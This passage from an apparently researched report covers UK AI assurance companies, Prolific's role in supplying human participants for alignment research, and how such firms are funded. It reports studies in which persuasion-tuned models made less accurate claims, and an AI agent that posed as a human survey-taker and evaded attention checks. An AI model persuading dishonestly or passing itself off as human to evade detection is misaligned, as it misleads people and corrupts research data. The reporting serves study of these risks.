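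This is much closer to the 2023 plan than Disco is. A safety team could use such regions to look for harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, which was one of Rumbelow's arguments for the method. But Disco analyses tables of data, so its subscribers aren't obviously paying for a better version of exemplar partitioning.

### Who would buy an explanation

Leap may have changed direction because of its founder's interests or because it lacked buyers, and other companies' choices give a little evidence about which. British companies have mostly offered explanations as one feature of a larger product. Seldon, a London company known mainly for software that runs machine-learning models, offered them through a code library called Alibi. Holistic AI includes them in its own library alongside tests for bias. A bank that needs to tell a customer why it refused a loan may find such a library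 sufficient, and has little reason to pay a specialist to investigate everything its model has learned.

Some American companies have stayed closer to Leap's original idea. Goodfire still publishes research on the insides of models. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun found that most concepts in the vision models they examined need several dimensions to describe, not one direction. Guide Labs builds its own language model to be easier to interpret. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the model learned without explicit training, including one for British spelling. Neither piece of research shows that customers are paying for this work.

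There may also be a scientific reason to focus on discovery. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are good at finding concepts nobody has named but poor at acting on concepts people already know. Its suggested uses include the social and health sciences as well as AI safety. An AI developer that wants to detect a known danger may therefore do better with a simpler method, while a scientist who doesn't know what to look for is a more natural customer.

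Investors like AI for science. Inherent, another London company, raised $50 million in 2026 for AI agents that help with open-ended discovery, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026). That investment may have made Leap's new market look attractive. It also suggests that Leap faces well-funded competition, but it doesn't indicate how much laboratories will pay.

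A lack of buyers for safety-focused interpretability seems the more likely reason Leap changed direction, while Rumbelow's long interest in science explains the new one. There were only ever a few leading AI developers to sell to, and they can do this research themselves. Rumbelow has also put the code for exemplar partitioning on GitHub and is trying to make it easier for other researchers to use, so a developer can try it without buying anything from Leap.

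## Prolific and human participants for alignment research

Prolific finds people to take part in other organisations' studies. Alignment means steering an AI system's behaviour towards a set of preferences or values, and researchers need to study people to find out what those are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several of a chatbot's replies to the same message, and a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

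Human participants judge finished systems and provide baselines. A model's score of 70% at spotting scam emails means little unless researchers know how well ordinary people do. Participants are also the subjects of studies on how AI affects its users, such as whether a chatbot changes their political opinions.

Language models can stand in for people in some of this work. A 2026 study in Nature, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, found that models such as GPT-4 could predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. But according to an article from QUT, an Australian university, simulated respondents can't directly replace real ones. Asking a model whether models match human preferences would also be circular.

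### From academic surveys to AI training

Two doctoral students at Oxford founded Prolific in 2014 because they had trouble recruiting participants, according to *Prolific*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra. Researchers at the time usually recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where bots and people using auto-clicking software were spoiling the data. Prolific checked participants' identities and showed researchers what each participant would earn.

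Prolific became profitable in 2020. *Prolific announces £25m funding to improve AI systems* (Haycraft Mee, 2023) describes strong demand from organisations that wanted human feedback on their models. By 2023 Prolific had 120,000 active participants, and more than half its customers were in the United States, including Google and Stanford University.

According to Asplund's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, Prolific began earning more of its revenue in 2024 from AI developers training frontier models. These developers sign large contracts that bundle participants' pay with selection and quality checks. Asplund estimates that Prolific's annualised revenue was about $350 million in April 2026, including participants' pay. At the standard corporate fee, Prolific's own share would be about $105 million, though nobody outside the company knows its margin on the large contracts.

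Sacra also reports that Prolific delivered more than 8 million hours of human input in 2025. At $12 an hour plus the corporate fee, those hours would have cost customers about $137 million. If both figures are right, the company either grew very fast or sold many hours of work by much better-paid specialists.

### What a customer pays for

A university team might use Prolific to have 300 British adults spend 20 minutes rating a chatbot's replies. The team sets the pay and chooses who may take part, with more than 300 filters available, such as age, language and occupation. Eligible participants do the task in the team's survey software, and the team then approves their work. If the team doesn't act within 21 days, Prolific automatically approves the work and pays the participants.

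At the £9 an hour that Prolific recommends, participants earn £3 each, or £900 in total. According to *What is your pricing?*, Prolific adds a fee of one third for universities and charities and 42.857% for companies. The university would pay £1,200 and a company about £1,286, before any VAT on the fee.

The reward is fixed, so the hourly rate falls if the task takes longer than the team expected. If the median participant takes 40 minutes, a £3 reward pays £4.50 an hour, below the £6 minimum. Prolific then requires the team to make up the difference, and suspends researchers who refuse.

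Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* lists "bank-grade ID verification" and more than 110 checks before participants reach a study. An optional check then looks for automated behaviour, such as odd mouse movements or pacing, and another looks for chatbot text pasted into written answers.

Since March 2026 Prolific has also offered customers credits worth double their costs for any submission that its own bot check flags as coming from an AI agent. On its page, Prolific promises the credits for agents that its checks "miss", but customers can't claim for an agent that fools the bot check, even if they catch it by another method.

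### When two raters agree

A customer who buys ratings needs to know whether they are consistent. Suppose two raters label the same replies safe or unsafe and agree on 80% of them. If each calls half the replies safe, they would agree on 50% by guessing. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

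Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The same 80% agreement can be no better than chance when one label is rare. If each rater calls 90% of the replies safe, they would agree by chance on (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82% of them, and kappa is about −0.11. The two raters never called the same reply unsafe, and a safety team most needs to know which replies are unsafe.

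Low agreement can mean that raters were careless, but on questions of value it can also mean that people want different things. In that case, training raters more would only hide the disagreement.

### PRISM and whose preferences count

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to record such disagreement in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Each participant answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then had up to six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" before continuing with their favourite.

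The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and what the conversations were about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. One model did well on controversial subjects and badly on ordinary ones.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a sample of people choose one model for everybody. Small samples were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. When the sample was 100 white Americans, their choice suited the country as a whole quite well but left non-white Americans worse off. Even the most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models they saw. A developer that trains one chatbot on everybody's average preference will therefore disappoint many people, however good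 its data are.

Prolific's records of where participants live allowed separate studies in 33 countries, so that the most active countries didn't dominate the sample. Prolific also supplied samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, ethnicity and gender, though these were somewhat skewed and needed correction. The full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all participants spoke English.

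The task took 70 minutes on average at £9 an hour, so the participants earned about £15,750 in total. With today's academic fee, recruitment would cost £21,000, which is cheap for a dataset that other researchers can reuse.

### Political persuasion with 76,977 participants

Studies of AI's effects on people often need much larger samples. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 9,800 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference.

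*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults recruited through Prolific. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is their average final rating minus that of a control group that had no such conversation.

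Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point. Training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. At least a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

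The persuasive models were often less truthful. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A company that trains a model to win arguments may therefore make it less honest without intending to.

A writing test kept out people who couldn't or wouldn't hold a conversation, and the rest talked for seven turns on average, although two were enough to get paid. No more than 3.5% dropped out between starting the experiment and giving a final opinion. If many people who disliked being lectured had left, the models would have looked more persuasive than they were. Hackenburg and colleagues found some signs of uneven dropout, but their main results held when they assumed that no one who left had changed their mind.

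Paid participants may still be unusually patient. The researchers doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot in their own time.

### HUMAINE, Prolific's own evaluation

Prolific also runs studies itself. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study for which Prolific recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. The sample covered 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a subject, sent the same messages to two unnamed models, and then picked the better one or declared a tie on four qualities and overall. Another model checked for low-effort answers, and Prolific removed people after three warnings.

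The statistical model behind the ranking gives the chance that a participant prefers model A to model B:

*P*(A wins) = e^*η* / (e^*η* + e^(−*η*) + *ν*)

Here *η* is A's advantage with that participant. It combines the difference in the models' general appeal with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. *ν* sets how common ties are. When two models are evenly matched, *η* is zero and the chance of a tie is *ν* / (2 + *ν*), so a *ν* of 0.22 gives ties 10% of the time and a *ν* of 3.7 gives them 65%. The researchers then weighted the groups to match the two countries' censuses.

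Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, but age made a large difference lower in the ranking. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A model's rank moved by 2.8 places on average between age groups, about twice as much as between political or ethnic groups. Prolific has an interest in this result because it sells samples balanced by age, but it released the data, so others can check the finding.

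On "Trust, Ethics & Safety", participants called a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversation rarely tests safety. The second explanation seems likely, since more than 70% of the conversations were requests for information. HUMAINE therefore mainly measures what people like, and the researchers recommend special scenarios for testing safety.

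### Participants who ask a chatbot

A participant who asks ChatGPT which of two replies is better gives the researcher ChatGPT's preference. If two raters both do this, their kappa may rise because both answers come from the same model. Researchers therefore can't detect the problem by measuring agreement and need other evidence.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on how often participants use AI to help with studies. In July 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants and asked some directly whether they had ever done so. About 11% said yes. Others saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Only some lists included the statement about using AI, so the difference in the average count estimates the share who had used it without revealing any individual's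 answer. This method gave 14%, and the gap between the two figures could be chance.

The researchers also persuaded 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories and Prolific records. Of these, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%.

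The 1% is far below the 34% of a 2024 Prolific sample who reported using AI for written answers, but the 34% is a share of people and the 1% is a share of pieces of work. The 1% could be too low, because about three-quarters of the participants regularly used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be too high, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably consult it more often than the average participant does.

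Prolific and its customers do little to discourage participants from using AI. Customers paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 on which they had made a decision and where the instructions clearly forbade AI. About half the assisted submissions involved ratings or multiple-choice answers, but Prolific's check for chatbot text covers only written answers. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking participants across studies, which makes sense because so few people are responsible.

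### Agents that pass as people

An AI agent can also complete a survey without a person's involvement. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent built with OpenAI's o4-mini and about 500 words of instructions. The agent took on an invented person's age, education and income, remembered its earlier answers, and imitated human typing, including occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

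Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier for an AI agent than staying undetected on a platform that checks identity and monitors behaviour over time. They are right that Westwood didn't test this. But a real person could pass the identity check and then let an agent do the work, so the platform would have to recognise the agent from its behaviour. One of the five critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

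In Prolific's own test, its check caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* That result is still compatible with missing about 2.4% of similar AI-completed surveys, and an agent designed to beat the check may evade it more often.

It is uncertain how many AI agents already take part in online studies. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, cites a comparison of 5,200 participants on ten platforms, in which the company's researchers detected agents at rates of 1% or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Such figures leave out agents that escape detection. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests, compared with 2.4%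 of people tested in person. A failed test doesn't prove that the participant was an agent, but differences this large give customers a good reason to choose their platform carefully.

### Who takes part and what they earn

Sehgal and colleagues counted about 168,000 active Prolific participants in the United States, Britain and Canada in 2026, and Sacra puts the worldwide total at over 200,000. A study that needs people in Nigeria or Indonesia therefore has few to choose from. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, for example, but not for traits that nobody recorded. Older people who do online studies for money are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, which could easily affect what they think of a chatbot.

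Pay also affects who takes part. Prolific cites research suggesting that studies of up to 15 minutes should pay about $12.50 an hour, and 30-minute studies about $16 an hour, to avoid attracting only people who will accept low pay. Prolific itself recommends $12 an hour and requires at least $8. A customer who follows its recommendation may therefore get a narrower sample than one who pays the rates suggested by the research.

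Fairwork's *Prolific (Cloudwork)*, from an Oxford University project that rates how platforms treat workers, credits the company with clear contracts and with making customers pay in advance. None of the ratings on the page gives it the extra point for ensuring a minimum or living wage, or any point for workers' representation. A missing point means Fairwork found no verifiable evidence, so it doesn't prove that everyone earns less than the minimum wage. But Prolific allows customers to pay £6 an hour, and mentions the national minimum wage only as something they "might also consider".

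Participants also don't share in the profits from what developers learn from them. Kirk and colleagues call the participation "thin" for this reason, although they designed PRISM to give people more of a say.

### Supplying research and paying for it

Prolific made PRISM and the persuasion experiments much easier, but the researchers paid Prolific. PRISM's support included grants from Meta and the US National Science Foundation. In the university team example, the academic discount is worth about £86, a small contribution to research. Customers studying shopping habits get the same discount.

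AI developers' spending may help researchers indirectly, because it helps pay for identity checks and a large pool of participants that a small university team could never build for itself. It could also hurt researchers if developers offer the most capable participants much more than £9 an hour.

HUMAINE comes closer to research funded by sales. Prolific employed the researchers, and the participants probably earned about £54,000 in total for roughly 24,000 comparisons. But the study also advertised Prolific's service, and its safety questions mostly produced ties.

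Companies also use the same service to train commercial models, and it is often hard to tell what a rating is for. A participant who prefers a polite, accurate answer may be making a chatbot safer, more popular or both. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 of their conversations to train a model that picked the most persuasive reply. They wanted to measure a danger, but a political campaign could hire participants through a similar service and use the same method to win votes.

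## Who finances the companies

Companies in this market get money from customer payments, venture capital, public grants and contracts, and philanthropy. Prolific, for example, had sales of £19.38 million in 2024, according to Endole's *Prolific Academic Ltd*, a summary of the company's official filings. Customers want a service they can use soon. A venture investor hopes to sell its stake in the company for much more than it paid. A government may want a finished tool, new knowledge or a larger British industry. A philanthropist wants to benefit the world, usually without receiving shares.

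Investors and philanthropists can want a company to spend its money differently. Suppose a testing company has £1 million to spend on either researchers or sales staff. The researchers could find and publish a better way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, while the sales staff could win contracts that rivals would otherwise get. Because rivals can use published research for free, an investor has good reason to prefer the sales staff, while a philanthropist would prefer the research.

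### What the accounts show

Small British companies can leave turnover (total sales) out of their public accounts, and Mindgard and Advai do. The figures below come from Endole's summaries, including *Mindgard Ltd* and *Advai Ltd*. Net assets are what a company owns minus what it owes.

| Company | Accounts to | Staff | Cash | Net assets | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | December 2024 | 145 | £5.77m | £84,000 | £19.38m |
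| Mindgard | December 2024 | 11 | £7.01m | £6.86m | Not disclosed |
| Advai | March 2025 | 21 | £144,000 | £746,000 | Not disclosed |

The summaries don't give profits or losses, but anyone can estimate them roughly from the change in net assets. If a company pays no dividends:

change in net assets = profit or loss + money from new shares

Mindgard raised $8 million (about £6.3 million) in December 2024, and its net assets rose by £4.47 million that year. If all the money arrived by the end of the year, the company lost about £1.8 million. The loss was smaller if some arrived in 2025. Either way, Mindgard had far more cash than its 11 employees could spend quickly, most of it from investors.

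Advai had about twice as many staff and a fiftieth of the cash. If each employee cost an illustrative £50,000 a year, its £144,000 would have covered less than two months of wages. Advai therefore almost certainly depended on regular payments from customers, of which the Ministry of Defence is the best known. It also had about £1 million in non-cash assets, which may include unpaid invoices. Net assets grew by £108,000 over the year, but Advai issued new shares in February 2025, so the increase may not have been profit.

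A company with so little cash can't fund a year of research in the hope that somebody will buy the result. It needs a customer who pays as the work proceeds, and that customer will have a large say in what the company works on. Mindgard can afford to wait longer for a buyer, but its investors will expect a return.

Prolific's accounts are harder to interpret. Its liabilities exceeded its assets by about £739,000 at the end of 2023, less than six months after it announced a £25 million investment. Endole lists only one shareholder, although at least two firms invested, so the money probably went to a parent company. If so, the accounts cover the business that serves customers but not everything the group owns. Turnover grew by 38% in 2024 and staff numbers by 42%.

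Sacra's estimate of $350 million for Prolific's annualised revenue in April 2026 looks far higher than its 2024 turnover of £19.38 million because the estimate includes participants' pay. Prolific might keep about $105 million (£78 million) of that, which would be four times its 2024 turnover. If the turnover in the accounts also includes participants' pay, the increase would be more than thirteenfold. A fourfold increase in little over a year is more believable, especially since Prolific had begun to sign large contracts with AI developers. The 2025 accounts, due in September 2026, should help to settle this.

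### The investment rounds

Geordie AI and AI Score are newer London firms that sell software for controlling AI agents, so their investors are counting on much the same demand as Holistic AI's investors are.

| Company | Date | Amount | Main investors or funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap Labs | April 2023 | $195,000 grant | Long-Term Future Fund |
| Leap Labs | Uncertain | $3m, unconfirmed | Speedinvest |
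| Prolific | July 2023 | £25m | Partech, Oxford Science Enterprises |
| Mindgard | 2023 | £3m | IQ Capital, Lakestar |
| Mindgard | December 2024 | $8m | .406 Ventures |
| Mindgard | August 2026 | $30m | Album VC |
| Holistic AI | March 2024 | Undisclosed | Mozilla Ventures |
| Advai | February and July 2025 | Undisclosed share issues | Not named |
| Geordie AI | September 2025 | $6.5m | General Catalyst, Ten Eleven Ventures |
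| Geordie AI | May 2026 | $30m | Balderton Capital |
| AI Score | September 2026 | $5.4m | Fuel Ventures |

Sacra lists no Prolific funding round after 2023. Before its 2023 round, Prolific had raised only about $1.4 million, from investors that included the American start-up programme Y Combinator, and had grown mainly on customer revenue. Haycraft Mee reports that Prolific had reinvested all its capital in growth since becoming profitable in 2020. Of the five companies, Prolific is therefore the best evidence that customers alone can support a business, though most of its business at that time was recruiting people for surveys.

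Holistic AI's finances are the least clear. Mozilla Ventures (2024) announced an investment in the company without giving the amount. The fund had started with $35 million and had already backed several other companies, so it probably invested no more than a few million dollars. Some company databases list far larger funding rounds for Holistic AI, possibly because they confuse it with a French start-up that once used the same name. Those figures need confirmation from a filing or an investor. Companies House's *Company Overview for HOLISTIC AI LIMITED* classes the British company as an IT consultancy. If the head office is now in the United States, the British accounts may cover only part of the business.

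### How investors steer the work

Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* reports that Mindgard will use its $30 million to expand product engineering, sales and marketing. Kahn (2026), in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*, reports that Geordie will spend most of its money on engineers and US sales. AI Score plans to develop its platform and sales, according to Tech.eu. Prolific wanted to add AI products and strengthen its American business. None of these announcements mentions safety research. The investors chose to back products, though some of the engineers may well do research, since a red-teaming product needs new attacks.

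Geordie's valuation helps to explain why sales matter so much. Kahn puts it at about $180 million after the investment, so the investors paid $30 million for roughly a sixth of the company. Many start-ups fail, and a venture fund needs large gains from the few that don't. Suppose these investors hope for ten times their money. Even if Geordie never issues another share, it must become worth:

10 × $180 million = $1.8 billion

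If a buyer would pay ten times annual sales, Geordie would need sales of $180 million a year to sell for $1.8 billion, for example from 1,800 customers who each pay $100,000. In May 2026 it had about 30 customers. The multiple is illustrative, but at any plausible one Geordie would need many more customers, and a paper on deceptive models would bring in few of them.

Competition also gives Geordie a good reason to sign up customers quickly, before they accept the AI agent controls that come with software they already own. Geordie's chief executive, Henry Comfort, told Kahn that the main threat was large software companies selling rival products to their existing customers. Microsoft, ServiceNow and OpenAI already include controls for AI agents in their larger packages.

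Geordie appears to offer its customers something useful. Comfort said that Owkin, a biotech company, discovered it had three times as many AI agents as it had realised. Geordie also said that a trial had reduced Owkin's exposure to risk by $12 million to $13 million, as measured by Owkin's own method. That figure is an estimate of losses that might have happened, not money saved. Still, it suggests that investors like these products because a security manager can put a price on the problem and ask for a budget. Pricing the risk that a model might one day deceive its operators would be much harder.

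AI Score has raised $6.4 million, including a $1 million round in November 2025, compared with Geordie's $36.5 million. AI Score's product shows managers and boards how their organisation uses AI, so it may appeal more to compliance departments. But both companies mostly promise to help organisations manage the AI they use, and their investors will want them to sell their products widely.

Investors also have a say through the board. By late 2025, at least two of Mindgard's five directors represented investors. Mindgard registered three charges in 2025, which give lenders a claim on a company's assets, so it has probably borrowed money as well. Lenders don't share in a company's success and mainly want it to earn enough to repay them on time. Advai's founders still had much more control. Endole lists both as people with significant control, which usually means each holds more than a quarter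 of the shares or votes.

### When a larger company buys the tester

Venture investors get their money back by selling their shares, often when a larger company buys the whole business. For Mindgard's investors, the obvious example of such a sale is OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, which makes a red-teaming tool. These sales matter to researchers because the new owner decides whether the work stays open. Promptfoo's tool was still listed as open source in 2026, after the purchase, so outsiders could still use and inspect it. But a buyer can have commercial reasons to keep a popular tool free while making the research behind the next version private.

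A sale also affects who will trust the company. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies human data to AI developers and competes with Prolific. Sacra says the investment made Scale's customers worry about the independence of their data, and that the resulting demand for neutral suppliers contributed to Prolific's growth. A developer might be even more reluctant to let a rival's subsidiary look for weaknesses in an unreleased model. A tester bought by a developer could therefore gain computing power and access to its owner's models, but lose the chance to study other developers' models.

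Prolific faces a related danger if it remains independent. A few well-funded developers could recruit their own participants or buy one of its competitors. Losing two or three of its largest customers might then cost Prolific much of the money that pays for its participant checks, which academic researchers also rely on.

Advai's founders say they want it to remain a sovereign British company, which would be hard to reconcile with selling it to an American one. Since they control it, they can probably refuse such a sale. But that makes Advai less attractive to venture investors, who would worry about how they could sell their shares. This may be part of the reason Advai has little cash.

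### Public grants and contracts

Public money paid for much of the research behind Mindgard's product, which came from years of doctoral work, and supported the company before it had many customers. When Mindgard raised £3 million in 2023, Lancaster University listed support from Innovate UK, the university's own innovation funding and a scheme of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The last two exist largely to bring university research into use. The private investment was meant to help sell the finished platform to ordinary companies, after intelligence organisations had used it first.

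*£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*, from the national research funder UKRI, describes a larger programme with a similar aim. UKRI brought small firms, large organisations and research bodies together in projects meant to speed up the adoption of responsible AI. Innovate UK, part of UKRI, also supported Holistic AI's platform for insurers. Such grants can pay for new methods, but a project meets their aim if companies adopt more AI, whether or not anyone else learns how to make it safe.

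Advai's early defence contracts were closer to research because the government paid for methods of attack and defence that didn't yet exist. The main difference from a grant is that the ministry chooses the problem, whereas researchers usually propose their own when they apply for a grant. The ministry can also keep the results secret.

Smaller grants pay for little research. RAI UK (2026), a publicly funded programme for responsible AI, divided almost £200,000 among 11 projects, or about £18,000 each. That would pay one researcher for a few months. The projects brought universities together with hospitals, charities and companies, so the money may be more useful for starting partnerships than for producing results.

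The government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund was supposed to be more ambitious. DSIT announced it in September 2025 to support research, prototypes and pilots of new assurance methods, especially for highly capable AI. That is almost exactly what supporters of the research view want from the market. But no award seems to be public yet. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated at the end of July, calls the fund active but says it "will issue" the £11 million, and names no recipient. The fund is also only half the size of a single Mindgard funding round.

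### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which pays for alignment research and has the clearest research purpose of any of these programmes. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, which drew more than 800 applicants. AISI shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and chose 60 after outside experts and a board reviewed them. The £27 million total would average about £450,000 a project.

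Some of that money comes from the companies whose models the research may help to control. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. OpenAI argued that no single organisation can ensure that very advanced AI is safe, and that some ideas are better pursued outside the leading developers. OpenAI would gain if the research worked, but so would its competitors. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project, as do several governments and charitable funders.

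UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed companies to apply for funding, as well as universities and non-profits. AISI's announcement doesn't give the number of for-profit companies, British or otherwise, among the 60 winners. The three projects it describes come from the non-profit LawZero, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere, and researchers at Stanford.

An earlier AISI programme better shows how companies do in such competitions. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the winners of 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting society from AI failures. Judging by the winners' names, only one grant went to a company on its own, the health technology firm Newton's Tree. Companies were partners in two others, one led by King's College London and one by the Health and Safety Executive, a public body. Universities and research institutes won almost all the rest.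 None of the five London companies won a grant, although the list doesn't show whether any applied.

The payment terms make such grants harder for small companies to take on. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on agreed milestones. If a £450,000 project lasted a year, a company would have to spend £37,500 before its first payment arrived, and perhaps twice that if the payment came late. A university could easily cover £75,000, but that was half the cash Advai held in March 2025. The rules allow one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

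The programme is also hard to plan around. The government announced the awards in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It expected a second round then, and AISI said applications would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026 and that AISI expected to offer other academic grants instead. A company that had hired a researcher in the hope of a second grant would have needed another source of money for the salary.

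AISI also offers to connect projects with private investors who want to develop commercial solutions to alignment problems. This could help a company turn a grant-funded method into a product, as supporters of for-profit safety work recommend. But the investors would want a return, so the company might have to choose between improving the method and finding customers for it.

### Leap Labs' grant and its investors

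Leap Labs has already faced such a choice. In April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that supports work on catastrophic risks, gave Rumbelow $195,000. ARM Fund, which the same team of grantmakers set up, records it as a grant for technical AI safety research. At an illustrative $100,000 a year per person, the grant would have paid two researchers for about a year.

The company then seems to have attracted venture capital. Speedinvest's *Leap Labs* lists it in the investment firm's network of start-ups, and Extruct AI's *Leap Laboratories Analysis* reports that Speedinvest led a $3 million investment. The reported date, 1 January 2023, is probably a placeholder, because Leap registered its British company more than seven weeks later. The amount also needs confirmation, but if it is right, investors put in about 15 times as much as the philanthropists did.

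Leap Laboratories' British accounts reveal little about its funding. CorpSignals' *Leap Laboratories Ltd* reports three employees and current assets of £26,860, which would be a tiny sum for a company that had recently raised millions. But the company's founding post, *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*, describes it as an American company, so most of its money may be in the United States.

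Rumbelow had long been interested in scientific discovery, so Leap's investors can't be solely to blame for its later move into tools for scientists. But the grant gave its funders no obvious way to object to the change. A philanthropist can set conditions on how a company spends a grant, but once the money is spent, the founders are free to sell something else. Investors keep their shares and often a seat on the board. A safety funder who wants a company to keep doing research may therefore need to buy shares or pay for the work in stages.

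### Who pays for research and who pays for growth

Research grants, whether from the Alignment Project or a philanthropic fund, are the clearest source of money for safety research, because their funders choose projects for what people might learn from them and don't need anyone to buy the result. Venture capital most clearly pays for sales growth, though it can also finance research. Mindgard's funding lets Garraghan spend more time on research, but the investors need that research to make the product easier to sell.

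Customers' payments fall between the two. Prolific could afford to run HUMAINE because it already had a business, but the study's participants earned about £54,000, less than a third of 1% of the company's 2024 turnover. Including the study designers' salaries would raise that share, but probably not enough to make research a large part of what customers pay for. More of what Advai's customers pay may go towards new methods, but they can insist on keeping those methods secret.

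The imbalance in 2026 was more in who could get the money than in how much there was. Mindgard and Geordie together raised $60 million, or about £44 million, compared with £38 million in the Alignment Project and the AI Assurance Innovation Fund combined. The innovation fund had no known recipients, and the Alignment Project's published examples were universities and a non-profit. A London company that wanted to hire safety researchers that year would have found it easier to raise money from investors who wanted it to hire sales staff than from either fund.

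## What the companies publish and whether safety researchers use it

A company that raised money to hire sales staff can still do safety research, and its publications are the best public record of whether it does. To count as safety research, a publication should contain a new method or finding, give enough detail for others to check it, and bear on advanced AI systems. These criteria exclude a brochure that claims a 99% detection rate without explaining the test. They also exclude a well-documented method for finding bias in a car insurance pricing formula, because it has little bearing on advanced AI systems.

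Leap Labs has published interpretability papers and Prolific has published its own comparison of chatbots, but Holistic AI, Advai and Mindgard are a better guide to assurance because they sell testing and governance.

### Holistic AI's two dozen papers

Holistic AI publishes far more than the other two. At the end of 2025, its own list had about 24 papers from 2023 onwards, counting multiple versions of a paper once. This includes four undated papers that are probably from 2024. The table groups the papers by what their titles suggest, so the categories are rough.

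| Subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and fairness | 11 | Gender bias when language models assess job applicants |
| Agents and software security | 3 | Diagrams of the steps an AI agent took |
| Explaining or steering models | 2 | Strengthening features inside a language model |
| False statements and document retrieval | 2 | A tool for measuring and reducing hallucination |
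| Personality traits in language models | 2 | How training affects a model's use of emoji |
| Finance, philosophy and other subjects | 4 | An essay on AI and existential risk |

Nearly half the papers are about bias, which makes sense for a company that audits hiring tools. Perhaps four of the 24 directly concern advanced systems: the three on agents and software security and the one on steering. A researcher who treats discrimination as a safety problem would also count the bias papers, for a total of about 15.

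In *Towards Auditing Large Language Models*, Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama (2023) assembled 52,751 examples for training software to recognise stereotypes in text. *HEARTS* (King, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expands the collection to 57,201 sentences and reports that leading language models score only 68% when asked whether a sentence contains a stereotype, on a measure that penalises both missed stereotypes and false alarms.

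Other researchers cite the work of King and colleagues in two papers on bias, *StereoDetect* (2025) and *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025). A citation can mean anything from adopting a method to listing it among the alternatives. These two are evidence that the company contributes to research on fairness, but not that people studying deceptive or uncontrollable AI use its results.

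### Steering a model from the inside

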